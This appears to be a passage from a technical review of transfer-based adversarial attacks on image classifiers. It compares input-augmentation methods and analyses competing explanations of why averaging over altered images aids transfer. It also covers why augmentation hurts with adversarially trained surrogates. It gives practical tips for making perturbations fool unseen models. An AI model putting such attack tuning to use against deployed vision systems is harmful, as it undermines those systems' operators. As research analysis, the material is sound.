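The benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows a rough comparison in the other direction. Their basic ensemble attack, which uses momentum and several convolutional networks but doesn't transform the image, hit the chosen label on the four transformers at most 0.9% of the time. L2T, with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, hit it 41.5% to 93.6% of the time. Strong augmentation of one network therefore helped transfer to a very different design far more than adding a few networks without augmentation.

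Targeted attacks can also transfer without augmentation. MBA, another attack in the benchmark, briefly retrains the surrogate and samples many slightly different versions of its weights. It doesn't augment the image, yet its success rates on the same transformers were 14.8% to 68.5%. Targeted attacks may need some kind of variety, which altering the image supplies with little computation.

The Google Cloud Vision test combined four surrogates with DI, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 18%. Repeating the test with the same four surrogates but no resizing, and again with resizing but only one surrogate, would separate their effects.

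## Why would averaging over altered images make a perturbation transfer?

Altering the image improves transfer even when every attack computes the same number of gradients, so extra computation can't be the whole explanation. The claim that augmentation prevents overfitting to the surrogate describes the result but doesn't explain how averaging produces it. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and each implies that transfer should correlate with a different property.

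| Account | What averaging does | What should go along with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Noise averaging | cancels the part of the gradient peculiar to one copy | the number of independent copies |
| Smoothing | makes the gradient change more slowly | the similarity of successive gradients |
| Implicit ensemble | makes one network act like several | how much the altered surrogate behaves like other networks |
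| Flat maxima | leads the attack to broad peaks of the loss | how slowly the loss falls around the adversarial example |

The accounts overlap, and some of the experiments that people cite for one of them support the others just as well.

### Cancelling what is peculiar to the surrogate

The simplest explanation is that the surrogate's gradient is a noisy measurement of a direction that would raise the loss of most networks, with noise that is specific to the surrogate. If altering the image changes the noise more than it changes the shared direction, averaging the gradients over several altered copies keeps that direction and cancels some of the noise.

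Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose the shared part has length 1 and the peculiar part has length 2, in both the surrogate and the victim, and that all the parts are at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras, each network's gradient has length √5. The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and here it is 1/(√5 × √5) = 0.20. Now average $n$ copies whose peculiar parts are also at right angles to each other. The shared part keeps its length and the peculiar part shrinks to $2/\sqrt n$, so the cosine with the victim's gradient becomes

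$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4/n}\,\sqrt5}.$$

Averaging over five copies gives 0.33, and averaging over twenty gives 0.41. No number of copies can give more than 0.45, because averaging never cancels the part specific to the victim.

Even cosines this small would make a real difference. If the gradient values behave like normally distributed random numbers, the surrogate's sign matches the victim's for 56% of the pixel values with one copy and for 63% with twenty. To a first approximation, the rise in the victim's loss is proportional to the cosine, so using twenty copies raises the loss about twice as much as using one.

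The illustration is optimistic, though, because every copy passes through the same weights, so some of the network's quirks will remain however the image is altered. The last column of the table assumes that half of the peculiar part, measured by squared length, is identical in every copy.

| Copies averaged | Cosine if all quirks vary | Cosine if half of them persist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
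| 5 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 0.45 | 0.26 |

(Both columns also assume that the shared part stays put, although resizing can displace it.)

If this account is right, transfer should keep rising with the number of copies, but more and more slowly. Two kinds of alteration should also do equally well with the same number of copies, provided their quirks are equally independent. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks with equal numbers of copies in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, a rewrite of their block stretch and shrink paper. The table shows how often four of them fooled CaiT, a vision transformer, with perturbations made on ResNet-18. FRO, the new attack, combines stretching with a tilt.

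| Attack | 10 copies | 21 copies | 101 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 54.0% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| DeCoWA | 56.3% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| OPS | 55.0% | 67.4% | 82.6% |
| FRO | 73.5% | 78.9% | 85.0% |

The first prediction holds. Going from 21 to 101 copies improves each attack only slightly more than going from 10 to 21. In the 2025 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues tested up to 401 copies and reported that every attack kept improving.

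The kind of alteration also matters a lot. FRO with 10 copies beats SIA with 101, and over the same range OPS gains 27.6 points while SIA gains 12.2. Noise averaging is consistent with this if SIA's copies share more quirks, as in the last column of the illustration. But then the kind of alteration would explain much of the difference, and researchers would have to measure how independent the quirks are. In a laboratory, where they can also inspect the victim, they could check directly whether the surrogate's averaged gradient moves closer to the victim's as the number of copies grows.

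### Smoothing the gradient

Yun and colleagues offer a different explanation. A gradient that changes sharply between nearby images probably reflects oddities in the surrogate's own class boundaries. Averaging makes the gradient change more gradually, so those oddities should have less influence on the perturbation.

They prove the first half of this for Gaussian noise. Suppose the surrogate's loss never changes faster than $I$ per unit of distance, which means that its gradient $g(x)$ is never longer than $I$. The gradient itself may still jump suddenly from one image to the next. Let $\hat g(x)$ be the average of $g(x+z)$ over random noise $z$, which has mean zero and standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Then $\hat g$ can't change faster than

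$$\frac{I}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\,\frac{I}{\sigma}.$$

To prove it, write the average as an integral over the noisy images $t = x+z$, where $\varphi$ is the density of the noise:

$$\hat g(x) = \int g(t)\,\varphi(t-x)\,dt.$$

On the right-hand side, $x$ appears only in $\varphi$, which is smooth, so the average has a derivative even where $g$ jumps. If the image moves in a direction $u$ of length 1, the average changes at the rate

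$$\int g(t)\,\frac{u\cdot(t-x)}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi(t-x)\,dt.$$

Since $g$ is never longer than $I$, the length of this is at most

$$\frac{I}{\sigma^2}\int |u\cdot(t-x)|\,\varphi(t-x)\,dt = \frac{I}{\sigma^2}\cdot\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{I}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}.$$

The middle step holds because $u\cdot(t-x)$ is the noise along a single direction. It is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so its average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$.

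The published theorem has σ² in the denominator where the corrected formula has σ, because a factor of σ² was mistakenly written as σ in the last line of the proof. A one-dimensional example confirms the correction. If the loss is $|x|$, then $I = 1$ and the gradient jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. With σ = 2, the averaged gradient has a slope of 0.40 at zero, which is exactly the corrected limit, while the published formula allows only 0.20. The error doesn't affect the conclusion that more noise makes the averaged gradient smoother.

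Yun and colleagues also extend the result to other kinds of added noise, and this theorem needs a repair as well. The rate of change is at most $I \cdot A$, provided that

$$\int |\nabla \varphi(z)|\,dz \le A.$$

The published condition puts the absolute value outside the integral. For any ordinary smooth density, the upward and downward slopes then cancel, so the integral is zero and the theorem would imply that the averaged gradient never changes. The proof works unchanged if the absolute value is moved inside.

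Even after the repair, the theorem covers only random noise added to the image. Resizing and dimming don't add random noise, and greyscale isn't random. Yet greyscale performed best when Yun and colleagues tested ten augmentations by adding them one at a time. They acknowledge they can't show that all their augmentations meet the theorem's condition.

The second half of the argument, that smoothness improves transfer, has no proof, and smoothness alone isn't enough. The three-pixel cat classifier from the first section is as smooth as a classifier can be, since its gradient points the same way for every image. The perturbation computed on it still failed against a victim model whose last weight had the opposite sign.

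To test the link, Yun and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 and measured the cosine between the gradients at consecutive steps. Attacks with more similar gradients tended to transfer better to the other eleven networks. The two large mixtures had more similar gradients than every other attack except Gaussian noise combined with DI, SI and TI, but that combination transferred slightly less well than the smaller mixture. Yun and colleagues conclude that something besides smoothness may influence transfer.

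Noise averaging suggests what that might be. In the illustration above, if all the quirks vary between copies, two separate averages of twenty copies have a cosine of 0.83 with each other and 0.41 with the victim's gradient. If half the quirks persist, the two averages have a higher cosine with each other, 0.97, because they share the persistent quirks as well as the useful part, but their cosine with the victim's gradient drops to 0.25. Gaussian noise may behave like the second case, since a noisy photograph still has every object in the same place and at the same size. This is only a guess, because Yun and colleagues compared the surrogate's gradients with each other, not with a victim's.

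### One network standing in for several

In the implicit-ensemble account, running the surrogate $f$ on an image altered by $T$ amounts to running another network, $f \circ T$, on the original image. Averaging over altered copies then cancels quirks in the same way as averaging over separately trained networks. This account adds to plain noise averaging the claim that the altered surrogates resemble real victim networks. If they do, copies that the surrogate can't recognise should be of little use, which fits the failure of the long serial chains of alterations that Yun and colleagues tried.

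Liu and colleagues argue that a fair comparison must use the same number of copies for each method, because that number is the size of the implicit ensemble. In their 2025 version, they used 21 copies per step and DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. Perturbations made by shuffling and rotating blocks (BSR) fooled a vision transformer 48.9% of the time, and those made by stretching and shrinking blocks fooled it 72.1% of the time. So the members of an ensemble matter as well as their number, but this doesn't show that they act like other networks. Better copies could have helped for any of the reasons in the first table.

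The 2026 version comes closer to testing the claim. Liu and colleagues split the surrogate into a *front end*, the early layers that first encode the image, and the rest. All members of the implicit ensemble have the same weights, so they can differ only in how the alteration changes the signals passing through them. Liu and colleagues reason that if those differences also appear in the victim's front end, they are less likely to be peculiar to the surrogate.

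To measure this, they made 21 altered copies of each of 1,000 photographs and fed them to early layers of ResNet-18 and of a vision transformer. For each network, they recorded how much its responses differed between each pair of copies. They then compared the two sets of differences using the *gap*, which is the average discrepancy between them, and the correlation, which shows whether pairs of copies that produce similar responses in one network also do so in the other.

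| Attack | Gap | Correlation | Success on the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRO | 0.055 | 0.92 | 69.1% |
| SIA | 0.116 | 0.80 | 47.0% |
| OPS | 0.126 | 0.93 | 58.3% |
| DeCoWA | 0.193 | 0.87 | 53.7% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that FRO has the smallest gap, but the gap doesn't rank the other attacks correctly. SIA has the second-smallest gap of the four and transfers worst. The correlation ranks the attacks better, since only FRO and OPS are out of order and their correlations are almost equal. It is unclear whether that pattern would hold for more attacks. The study also included SID, which has a correlation of 0.86, but the paper gives its success rate as 62.2% in one table and 46.4% in another for what should be the same test. Only the lower figure would roughly fit the pattern.

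The choice of early layers is also somewhat arbitrary. The members share all their weights, so researchers could compare their responses at any depth. Liu and colleagues say that early-layer responses aren't the direct source of transfer, and that a small gap means little unless the copies also differ enough from each other.

If the benefit comes from having several slightly different networks, creating those differences without altering the image should also work. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*, added random noise to the signals in one of the surrogate's early layers instead of altering the image. The attack uses momentum and computes one gradient per step, with new noise each time. The average success rate over seven victims rose from 55.6% to 61.6% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and from 44.1% to 55.1%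 with VGG-19. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, it rose only from 45.2% to 47.9%.

So varying the network directly can improve transfer, as the implicit-ensemble account predicts. The comparison with plain momentum is fairly informative, though Wang and colleagues tuned the noise strength for each surrogate. They also report that their attack beat DI and TI, but they ran both with a toolbox's default settings, and both mostly did worse than plain momentum. That result conflicts with nearly every other comparison of DI and momentum, so the default settings probably caused it.

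Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to greater diversity. They compared the surrogate's class scores for a clean photograph with its scores after either altering the photograph or adding the internal noise. The cosine similarity averaged 0.915 for altered photographs and 0.897 for internal noise. This difference is small compared with the variation between photographs, and stronger noise would presumably have made it larger, so it is weak evidence about why the attack works.

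### Broad peaks of the loss

The flat-maxima account borrows an idea from training. Some researchers think a network does better on new data when small changes to its weights barely affect its loss. By analogy, a perturbation should transfer better when small changes to the perturbed image barely reduce the surrogate's loss.

The surrogate's loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is an allowed image. The victim's landscape may have similar peaks in slightly different places. For example, in one dimension, the surrogate might have a narrow peak of height 10, where the loss at distance $d$ from the top is $10-d^2$, and a broad peak of height 9, where it is $9-0.1d^2$. An attacker who maximises the surrogate's loss will choose the narrow peak. If the victim has the same peaks shifted by 3, the image at the top of the surrogate's narrow peak has a loss of 1 on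 the victim, while the image at the top of the broad peak has a loss of 8.1.

When the loss is averaged over copies with added noise of standard deviation σ, it is $10-\sigma^2$ around the narrow peak and $9-0.1\sigma^2$ around the broad one, so the broad peak becomes the better choice once σ exceeds about 1.05. An attack that averages over noise therefore favors flat maxima, whether or not it was designed to.

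Other attacks explicitly search for flat regions, where the loss changes slowly. Qin and colleagues' reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) and the benchmark's MEF both try to raise the loss at the nearby points where it is lowest. PGN ("penalise gradient norm") searches for places where the gradient is small.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that RAP and PGN can both settle in the wrong place. They define two measures of flatness within a radius ξ of the adversarial example. In terms of the ordinary loss $J$, these are

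$$\Psi_0 = \max_{x'}\,\big[J(x^{adv}) - J(x')\big], \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi\,\max_{x'}\,\|\nabla J(x')\|_2,$$

where $x'$ ranges over the neighbourhood. The first is the largest drop in loss and the second is the steepest slope times the radius. By their account, RAP keeps $\Psi_0$ small and can get stuck if it searches too small an area. PGN keeps $\Psi_1$ small but can be fooled by a patch that is flat in places and has sharp changes close by. They call this *deceptive flatness*, and their own attack, AFA, combines the two measures.

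The definitions don't quite support this criticism of PGN. Over a distance ξ, the loss can't fall by more than ξ times the steepest slope on the way, so $\Psi_0$ is never larger than $\Psi_1$ when the neighbourhood is an ordinary ball. If $\Psi_1$ is small, there is no steep drop within the radius. PGN could still miss a drop outside the radius, or one inside it because it checks only a few points. The second is quite plausible, since PGN samples 20 points per step and an image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. But that would be a problem with the sampling, and a second measure of flatness checked at equally few points could miss the same drop.

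Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that they describe as a theoretical guarantee of transfer. Roughly, it says that the victim's average loss near the adversarial example is at least the surrogate's loss there, minus a flatness term, minus a term $D$ for how much the two networks' losses can differ nearby. A flatter peak does improve this bound. For the adversarial example itself, however, the definition of $D$ already gives

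$$J_{\text{victim}}(x^{adv}) \ge J_{\text{surrogate}}(x^{adv}) - D,$$

with no flatness term. The victim receives that one image, so flatness adds nothing to the guarantee that matters. Flatness helps if the victim's landscape is mainly a shifted version of the surrogate's, as in the example with two peaks, but the bound neither assumes this nor tests it.

In experiments, AFA transferred better than the earlier attacks. The table shows success rates for perturbations made on Inception-v3. The last column is for a version of Inception-v3 trained with ensemble adversarial training.

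| Attack | Inception-v4 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 80.6% | 23.7% | 17.0% |
| PGN | 90.5% | 50.7% | 64.4% |
| AFA | 95.2% | 56.7% | 73.0% |

It's doubtful that AFA's advantage comes from its flatness terms. At each step, the attack samples 20 points around the current image and computes four gradients near each one, $g_0$ to $g_3$. Zhang and colleagues first combined the four as

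$$g_0 + \lambda\left[\tfrac12(g_1-g_0)+\tfrac12(g_3-g_2)\right],$$

where the bracket represents flatness. They found that the total could change sign late in the attack, so they added $g_1+g_2+g_3$, and the success rate rose considerably. With their published settings, λ is only about 0.003. In the final formula, all four gradients therefore have weights within 0.2% of 1, and the attack is almost a plain average of 80 gradients per step.

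Flatness could still play a role through the choice of points, because some have a lower loss than others, and raising the loss where it is low flattens a peak. Comparing AFA with an average over 80 randomly chosen neighbours would test this. Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on three other attacks, and simple averaging did better each time.

There is little direct evidence that AFA finds flatter peaks. Zhang and colleagues plot the loss around adversarial examples made from four photographs, and AFA's peaks look flatter than those of the other attacks. But each plot covers only two random directions, and random changes to an image usually have little effect on a network's output. The plots could easily leave out the steep directions that matter for transfer.

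### Which findings separate the accounts?

The most widely reproduced finding, that more copies help but each extra copy helps less, fits all of these explanations. Averaging over more copies cancels more quirks, gives a steadier gradient, enlarges the implicit ensemble and estimates the height of a broad peak more accurately. The benefit of momentum also fits them all, since momentum averages gradients across steps. Yun and colleagues' correlation between gradient similarity and transfer isn't specific evidence for smoothing either, because cancelling random quirks would also make successive gradients more alike.

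The result for Gaussian noise is more useful. It shows that smoother gradients don't always transfer better, and it is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the flat-maxima explanation. Noise tests a perturbation at random points around the image, which is what an attacker looking for a broad peak would want. Yet adding noise to DI, SI and TI worked slightly worse than using those three alone, which took far fewer copies.

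Smoothness and flatness close to the image can't explain why large alterations help. AFA samples points within 48 units of each pixel's current value, but SIA turns blocks of the image upside down, which can change a pixel from black to white. Defenders of these explanations could count flipped and shifted versions of the picture as "nearby", but that comes close to saying that the perturbation should survive the alterations, which is common to every account.

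Changing the surrogate can reverse the ranking of the alterations. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 21 copies, FRO outperformed SIA on CaiT by 78.9% to 59.8% when the surrogate was ResNet-18. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, SIA outperformed FRO by 92.8% to 87.5%. Since the victim and the methods of altering the image were the same, the value of the copies must depend on how the surrogate responds to them, not only on how varied they look. Noise averaging and the implicit ensemble would both predict this.

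Those two accounts are the hardest to tell apart. The failure of long serial chains of transformations seems to favour the implicit ensemble, but a badly damaged image might also lose the shared part of the gradient, leaving nothing useful for averaging to keep. The effect of adding noise inside the network is also consistent with both accounts.

In the targeted benchmark, L2T, using altered copies and a single ResNet-50, often made transformers predict the chosen label, while the basic attack on several convolutional networks almost never did. This is slight evidence against the idea that altered copies stand in for other networks, because if they did, real networks should work at least as well. But the basic attack averaged over only a few networks, so the difference may just reflect how many different gradients each attack averaged.

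## Why does augmentation hurt when the surrogate is adversarially trained?

Jiang and Chen found that averaging over altered copies usually hurts transfer when the surrogate is adversarially trained, whereas the explanations so far all treat it as a benefit. Adversarially trained networks are common surrogates, and in that role they are called *robust surrogates*. As an attack resizes the image more often, success from ordinary surrogates rises while success from robust ones falls. Jiang and Chen call this the Scissors Effect because the two curves separate like scissor blades.

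In their main experiment, they ran MI-FGSM with and without DI on two ResNet-50 surrogates, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. The attack had ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255, and all four victims were ordinarily trained. This version of DI shrinks the image by up to 10% and pads it back to its normal size, whereas the original enlarges it.

| Victim | Ordinary surrogate | with DI | Robust surrogate | with DI |
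|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9% | 66.5% | 86.0% | 80.9% |
| Vision transformer | 34.9% | 49.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| Swin | 40.9% | 54.1% | 68.6% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 48.3% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 50.7% |
| Average | 44.0% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 65.7% |

DI adds 14.6 points on the ordinary surrogate but subtracts 10.3 on the robust one. The robust surrogate transfers better even with DI, so the best attack in the table uses the robust surrogate with no augmentation.

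The loss grew to 12.1 points when Jiang and Chen left out photographs that the victims get wrong even without an attack, so those photographs don't explain it. It ranged from 6 points on Inception-v3 to 19 on ConvNeXt, and with only four victims, the average is not very precise (the 95% interval is 7 to 17 points).

With a robust surrogate, DI hurts even when it is used less often. As the probability of resizing was raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the average success rate fell at every step for two robust surrogates and rose at every step for the ordinary one.

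At a perturbation budget of 4/255, DI lowered the success rate from 34.9% to 32.0% with the robust surrogate and raised it from 32.5% to 47.1% with the ordinary one. DI changed both rates in the same direction as in the table, but here the ordinary surrogate with DI is clearly the best choice. The robust surrogate's big lead in the table therefore depends on the larger budget.

### How little adversarial training it takes

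The two surrogates in the main experiment could differ in more than adversarial training. To isolate its effect, Jiang and Chen used a published series of ResNet-50 networks that differ only in the size of the perturbations they were trained on. With each network as the surrogate, they attacked two victims on 500 photographs.

| Training budget (out of 255) | Swin, no DI | Swin, with DI | Change on Swin | Change on vision transformer |
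|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 | +16.0 |
| 0.5 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 | −5.7 |
| 4 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 | −7.4 |
| 8 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 | −9.7 |

On Swin, DI already hurts at a training budget of half a brightness level. On the vision transformer, the changes at budgets of 0.5 and 1 are too small to distinguish from zero with 500 photographs, and DI clearly hurts only at 2 and above. For both models, a small amount of adversarial training removes a benefit of 13 points or more.

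On Swin, the harm seems to peak at a training budget of 2, partly because the attack has fewer successes to lose at higher budgets. As a share of the success rate without DI, the losses are 6%, 8%, 16%, 18% and 15%. The last three are about equal. On the vision transformer, the share keeps growing and reaches 15% at the highest budget.

The reversal also occurs outside this series and with surrogates other than ResNet-50. Jiang and Chen also attacked Swin and ConvNeXt using five robust networks as surrogates. These networks covered four methods of adversarial training and included transformers. DI lowered attack success by 4.5 to 18.7 points on all nine pairs in which the surrogate and victim had different designs.

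Similarity between the two networks doesn't explain the harm either. DI reduced transfer from a robust ResNet-50 to an ordinary ResNet-50 by 11.6 points. In the opposite direction, from an ordinary ResNet-50 to two robust ones, it increased transfer by 1.3 and 1.1 points.

### Ten attacks, but not ten separate tests

DI also hurts attacks other than MI-FGSM when the surrogate is robust. Jiang and Chen added it to ten attacks, including Admix, SSA, SIA, BSR and VMI, and ran each with a robust and an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogates and Swin as the target. DI lowered the success rate of all ten attacks with the robust surrogate and raised it for nine of them with the ordinary one.

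If these were ten independent tests and DI made no difference, all ten would fall by chance only once in 1,024 tries. But the attacks share a surrogate, a victim and a set of photographs, and many of them are built from the same parts. A photograph on which DI ruins one attack is therefore more likely to be one on which it ruins another. The average correlation between the attacks' results on individual photographs was 0.116, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent tests:

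$$\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.116} \approx 4.9.$$

So the ten attacks provide about as much information as five independent ones. The table shows the pooled change from adding DI, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. It includes only photographs that both networks classified correctly.

| Victim | Robust surrogate | Ordinary surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Swin | −3.9 (−4.8 to −3.0) | +0.8 (+0.3 to +1.4) |
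| ConvNeXt | −6.3 (−7.3 to −5.2) | +1.4 (+0.7 to +2.1) |

Chance was also an unlikely explanation in all four cells under a test that accounts for the overlap. The results for individual attacks are less certain. On the robust surrogate, four of the ten losses against Swin and nine of the ten against ConvNeXt were clearly different from zero. The gains on the ordinary surrogate are tiny compared with those in the main experiment, which used a different software library. The panel also has only one robust surrogate, however many attacks it includes.

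SSA, which rescales the image's frequencies, dropped far more than the others, from 41.8% to 26.2%. Jiang and Chen thought SSA might make the surrogate's gradient more consistent, so that the surrogate would behave as if it were even more robust. They recorded this prediction before testing it, and it was wrong. SSA and the other attacks they measured made the gradient less consistent on every surrogate they tried. They leave SSA's large drop unexplained.

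### Displacement and noise

The proposed explanation is that resizing moves the gradient away from its original direction on any surrogate, while averaging over resized copies removes noise from it. Adversarial training teaches a network to give steady answers when pixels change slightly, so its gradient has little noise for averaging to remove.

The noise-averaging illustration from the previous section shows how this could reverse the effect. There, the surrogate's gradient had a shared part of length 1 and a peculiar part of squared length 4, and the victim's gradient had length √5. Now suppose resizing also adds a displacement of squared length 1. It is the same in every copy, so averaging can't cancel it, and it is at right angles to everything else. If the peculiar part has squared length $N$, the cosine with the victim's gradient is

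$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+N}\,\sqrt5}\ \text{ without resizing,} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1+N/20}\,\sqrt5}\ \text{ with twenty resized copies.}$$

Resizing raises the cosine from 0.20 to 0.30 for the noisy surrogate ($N = 4$) but lowers it from 0.41 to 0.32 for a steadier one ($N = 0.2$). The steadier surrogate is still slightly ahead after resizing, as in the main experiment. DI draws only one copy per step, so momentum would have to do the averaging across steps. With ten copies, one for each step, the cosine would be 0.29 for the noisy surrogate and 0.31 for the steadier one.

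Jiang and Chen prove a more general version. Let ρ be the squared length of the steady part of the gradient divided by that of the noise. Let $c$ be the cosine between the steady part before and after resizing, and let $b$ be the factor by which resizing and averaging multiply the noise-to-signal ratio. If $c$ is positive and $b < c^2 < 1$, resizing improves the direction exactly when

$$\rho < \frac{c^2-b}{1-c^2}.$$

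In the illustration, $c^2 = 1/2$ and $b = 1/40$, so the threshold is 0.95. Resizing therefore helps when the squared noise is above about 1.05 and hurts when it is lower.

This shows that a reversal is possible, but the model behind it fits real networks badly. It treats resizing as a fixed linear operation on the gradient, and on real gradients the error in that approximation was larger than the gradient itself. Jiang and Chen used a related formula, which allows for random resizing, to calculate a threshold for each of seven new surrogates. The formula predicted that DI would hurt all seven, but DI helped five of them.

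Those thresholds are for updates that average over twenty copies. With one copy, as in DI, the formula would predict harm on nearly all seven. Momentum may be a large part of what the model is missing, because without some averaging across steps, nothing offsets the displacement.

### Measuring the two effects

To measure how steady a gradient is, Jiang and Chen define *local gradient consistency* (LGC). They change every pixel value by a random amount of at most 1/255, recompute the gradient, and take its cosine with the original gradient. LGC is the average over five such changes:

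$$\mathrm{LGC}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x,y),\ \nabla_x J(x+\xi_k,y)\big),$$

where $\xi_k$ is the $k$-th random change. A value of 1 means that these invisible changes leave the gradient's direction alone. The eight ordinary ImageNet classifiers they measured ranged from 0.36 for Swin to 0.90 for a vision transformer, with ResNet-50 at 0.64. Nearly all the robust networks scored 0.98 or more.

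They then measured noise and displacement directly by averaging the gradients of twenty resized copies of each photograph. The noise column in the table below shows how much that average varies from draw to draw, divided by how much a single gradient varies under tiny pixel changes, so values below 1 mean that DI removes noise. Displacement is the distance between the averaged gradient and the original one, as a multiple of the original's length.

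| Surrogate | Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise after ÷ before | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Vision transformer | 10.1 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (main experiment) | 37.3 | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| Robust vision transformer | 6,502 | 134.5 | 0.59 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (training budget 8/255) | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

DI reduced the noise on all six ordinary surrogates in the full set and increased it on eight of the nine robust ones. The average displacement was similar for the two groups, 0.98 and 0.85.

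Resizing multiplies the noise by 134.5, but the original noise was 1/6,502 of the signal, so after resizing it is still only about 2% of the signal. The extra noise can't do much damage by itself, so any harm on that network presumably comes from the displacement.

The displacement figures are harder to compare across the two groups, because on a noisy surrogate the distance from the original gradient includes the noise that averaging removed. On the ordinary ResNet-50, where signal and noise are about equal, removing all the noise without disturbing the signal would give a displacement of 0.71, so its displacement of 0.93 is partly an improvement. The figures are consistent with the explanation, but they don't show that resizing disturbs the useful part of both gradients equally.

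There is some sign that displacement matters among robust surrogates, where this problem mostly disappears. Three robust networks with newer designs had displacements of 0.59 to 0.71 and lost 4.5 to 6.1 points against Swin with DI. The robust ResNet-50 from the main experiment had a displacement of 0.92 and lost 12.3 points in the same test. But the networks differ in many other ways, and displacement doesn't track the losses within the series of ResNet-50s.

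The adversarially trained network in the last row of the table fits the explanation least well. Its gradient is as noisy as an ordinary network's, and DI removes nearly all of the noise, so DI should help. Instead, it lowers transfer by 6.6 points against Swin and 9.7 against the vision transformer. Jiang and Chen say that something other than the two measured quantities must determine the result for this network. They call the mechanism a candidate, not an established one.

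They also compared the surrogate's gradient with the victim's, which is a more direct test of any explanation based on averaging. At the clean image, DI raised the cosine between the signs of the two gradients by 0.0053 on average for an ordinary surrogate and lowered it by 0.0004 for robust ones. The second change is far too small to explain a loss of ten points. Alignment matched the results better when they measured it over all ten steps of the attack. On each of eight surrogate–victim pairs, DI changed the average alignment in the same direction as the success rate. The link was weaker for individual photographs, where the best of their measures accounted for about 12% of the variation in which ones DI affected.

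### Resizing or shifting?

Jiang and Chen tested DI's resizing and shifting separately and together, using an enlarged image, with six ordinary and twelve robust surrogate–victim pairs.

| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing only | Shifting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.3% | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Robust | 73.5% | 64.0% | 71.4% | 61.5% |

On robust surrogates, resizing lowers transfer by 9.7 points and shifting lowers it by 2.3, each averaged over the cases with and without the other. On ordinary surrogates, shifting raises transfer by 8.5 points and resizing by 4.4, averaged the same way. An attacker who doesn't know how a surrogate was trained could therefore shift the image without resizing it. In this table, shifting alone gains 9.8 points on ordinary surrogates and loses 2.1 on robust ones.

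In an abstract posted in June 2026, Jiang and Chen attributed roughly 67% of the harm to resizing. The current version of the paper doesn't give a single percentage because the share depends on which loss the resizing effect is compared with. The resizing effect is 81% of the loss from resizing and shifting together, but 68% of the loss from the complete DI procedure, which isn't quite the sum of those two parts.

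Enlarging the image also hurt more than shrinking it. On the same robust pairs, DI lowered the result by 14.2 points when it enlarged the image by up to 10% and by 9.1 points when it shrank the image by up to 10%. The original version of DI enlarges the image, so it may hurt robust surrogates more than the main experiment suggests.

Resizing probably hurts because it blurs the image, blending neighbouring pixels and removing fine detail. The robust surrogate lost 10.4 points with bilinear interpolation, the usual method, but only 5.1 with bicubic interpolation, which blurs less. On the ordinary surrogate, the choice of method made less than 2 points' difference.

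TI, which blurs the gradient, reduced transfer even more. Against Swin, it lowered the success rate of attacks from the robust surrogate by 18.4 points, compared with 6.9 for DI applied half the time. A robust network's gradient is already fairly smooth, so blurring has little noise to remove.

### Predictions on new surrogates

If noise decides whether DI helps, LGC should reveal the answer before anyone runs the attack. The rule Jiang and Chen tested was to turn DI off whenever a surrogate's average LGC is above 0.92. They fixed the threshold, recorded predictions for seven ImageNet surrogates they hadn't attacked from before, and only then ran the attacks. (No outsider timestamped the predictions, so readers have to take the order on trust.)

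All seven predictions had the right sign. DI raised attack success from the five ordinary surrogates by 9.8 to 23.3 points and lowered it from the two robust ones by 2.2 and 0.8 points, though the 0.8-point drop could be chance. The two robust surrogates were trained with methods that hadn't been used to develop the rule, and their drops are much smaller than those of the robust ResNet-50s.

However, a rule of turning DI off for adversarially trained surrogates would have given the same seven predictions. Across 27 combinations of network and dataset, LGC and the training method each gave the correct prediction 21 times. LGC could be useful for a downloaded network of unknown origin, but Jiang and Chen didn't test it on one.

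The rule also works badly when applied to each photograph separately. On two ordinary surrogates with fairly high LGC, it turned DI off for many photographs and scored 7.4 and 6.4 points lower than leaving DI on.

### Small images and robust victims

The reversal is much weaker on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. With DI applied half the time, four ordinary surrogates gained 2.1 to 3.9 points, while two robust ones lost 4.3 and 3.6 points. When DI was applied every time, the ordinary surrogate in the main CIFAR-10 test gained almost nothing.

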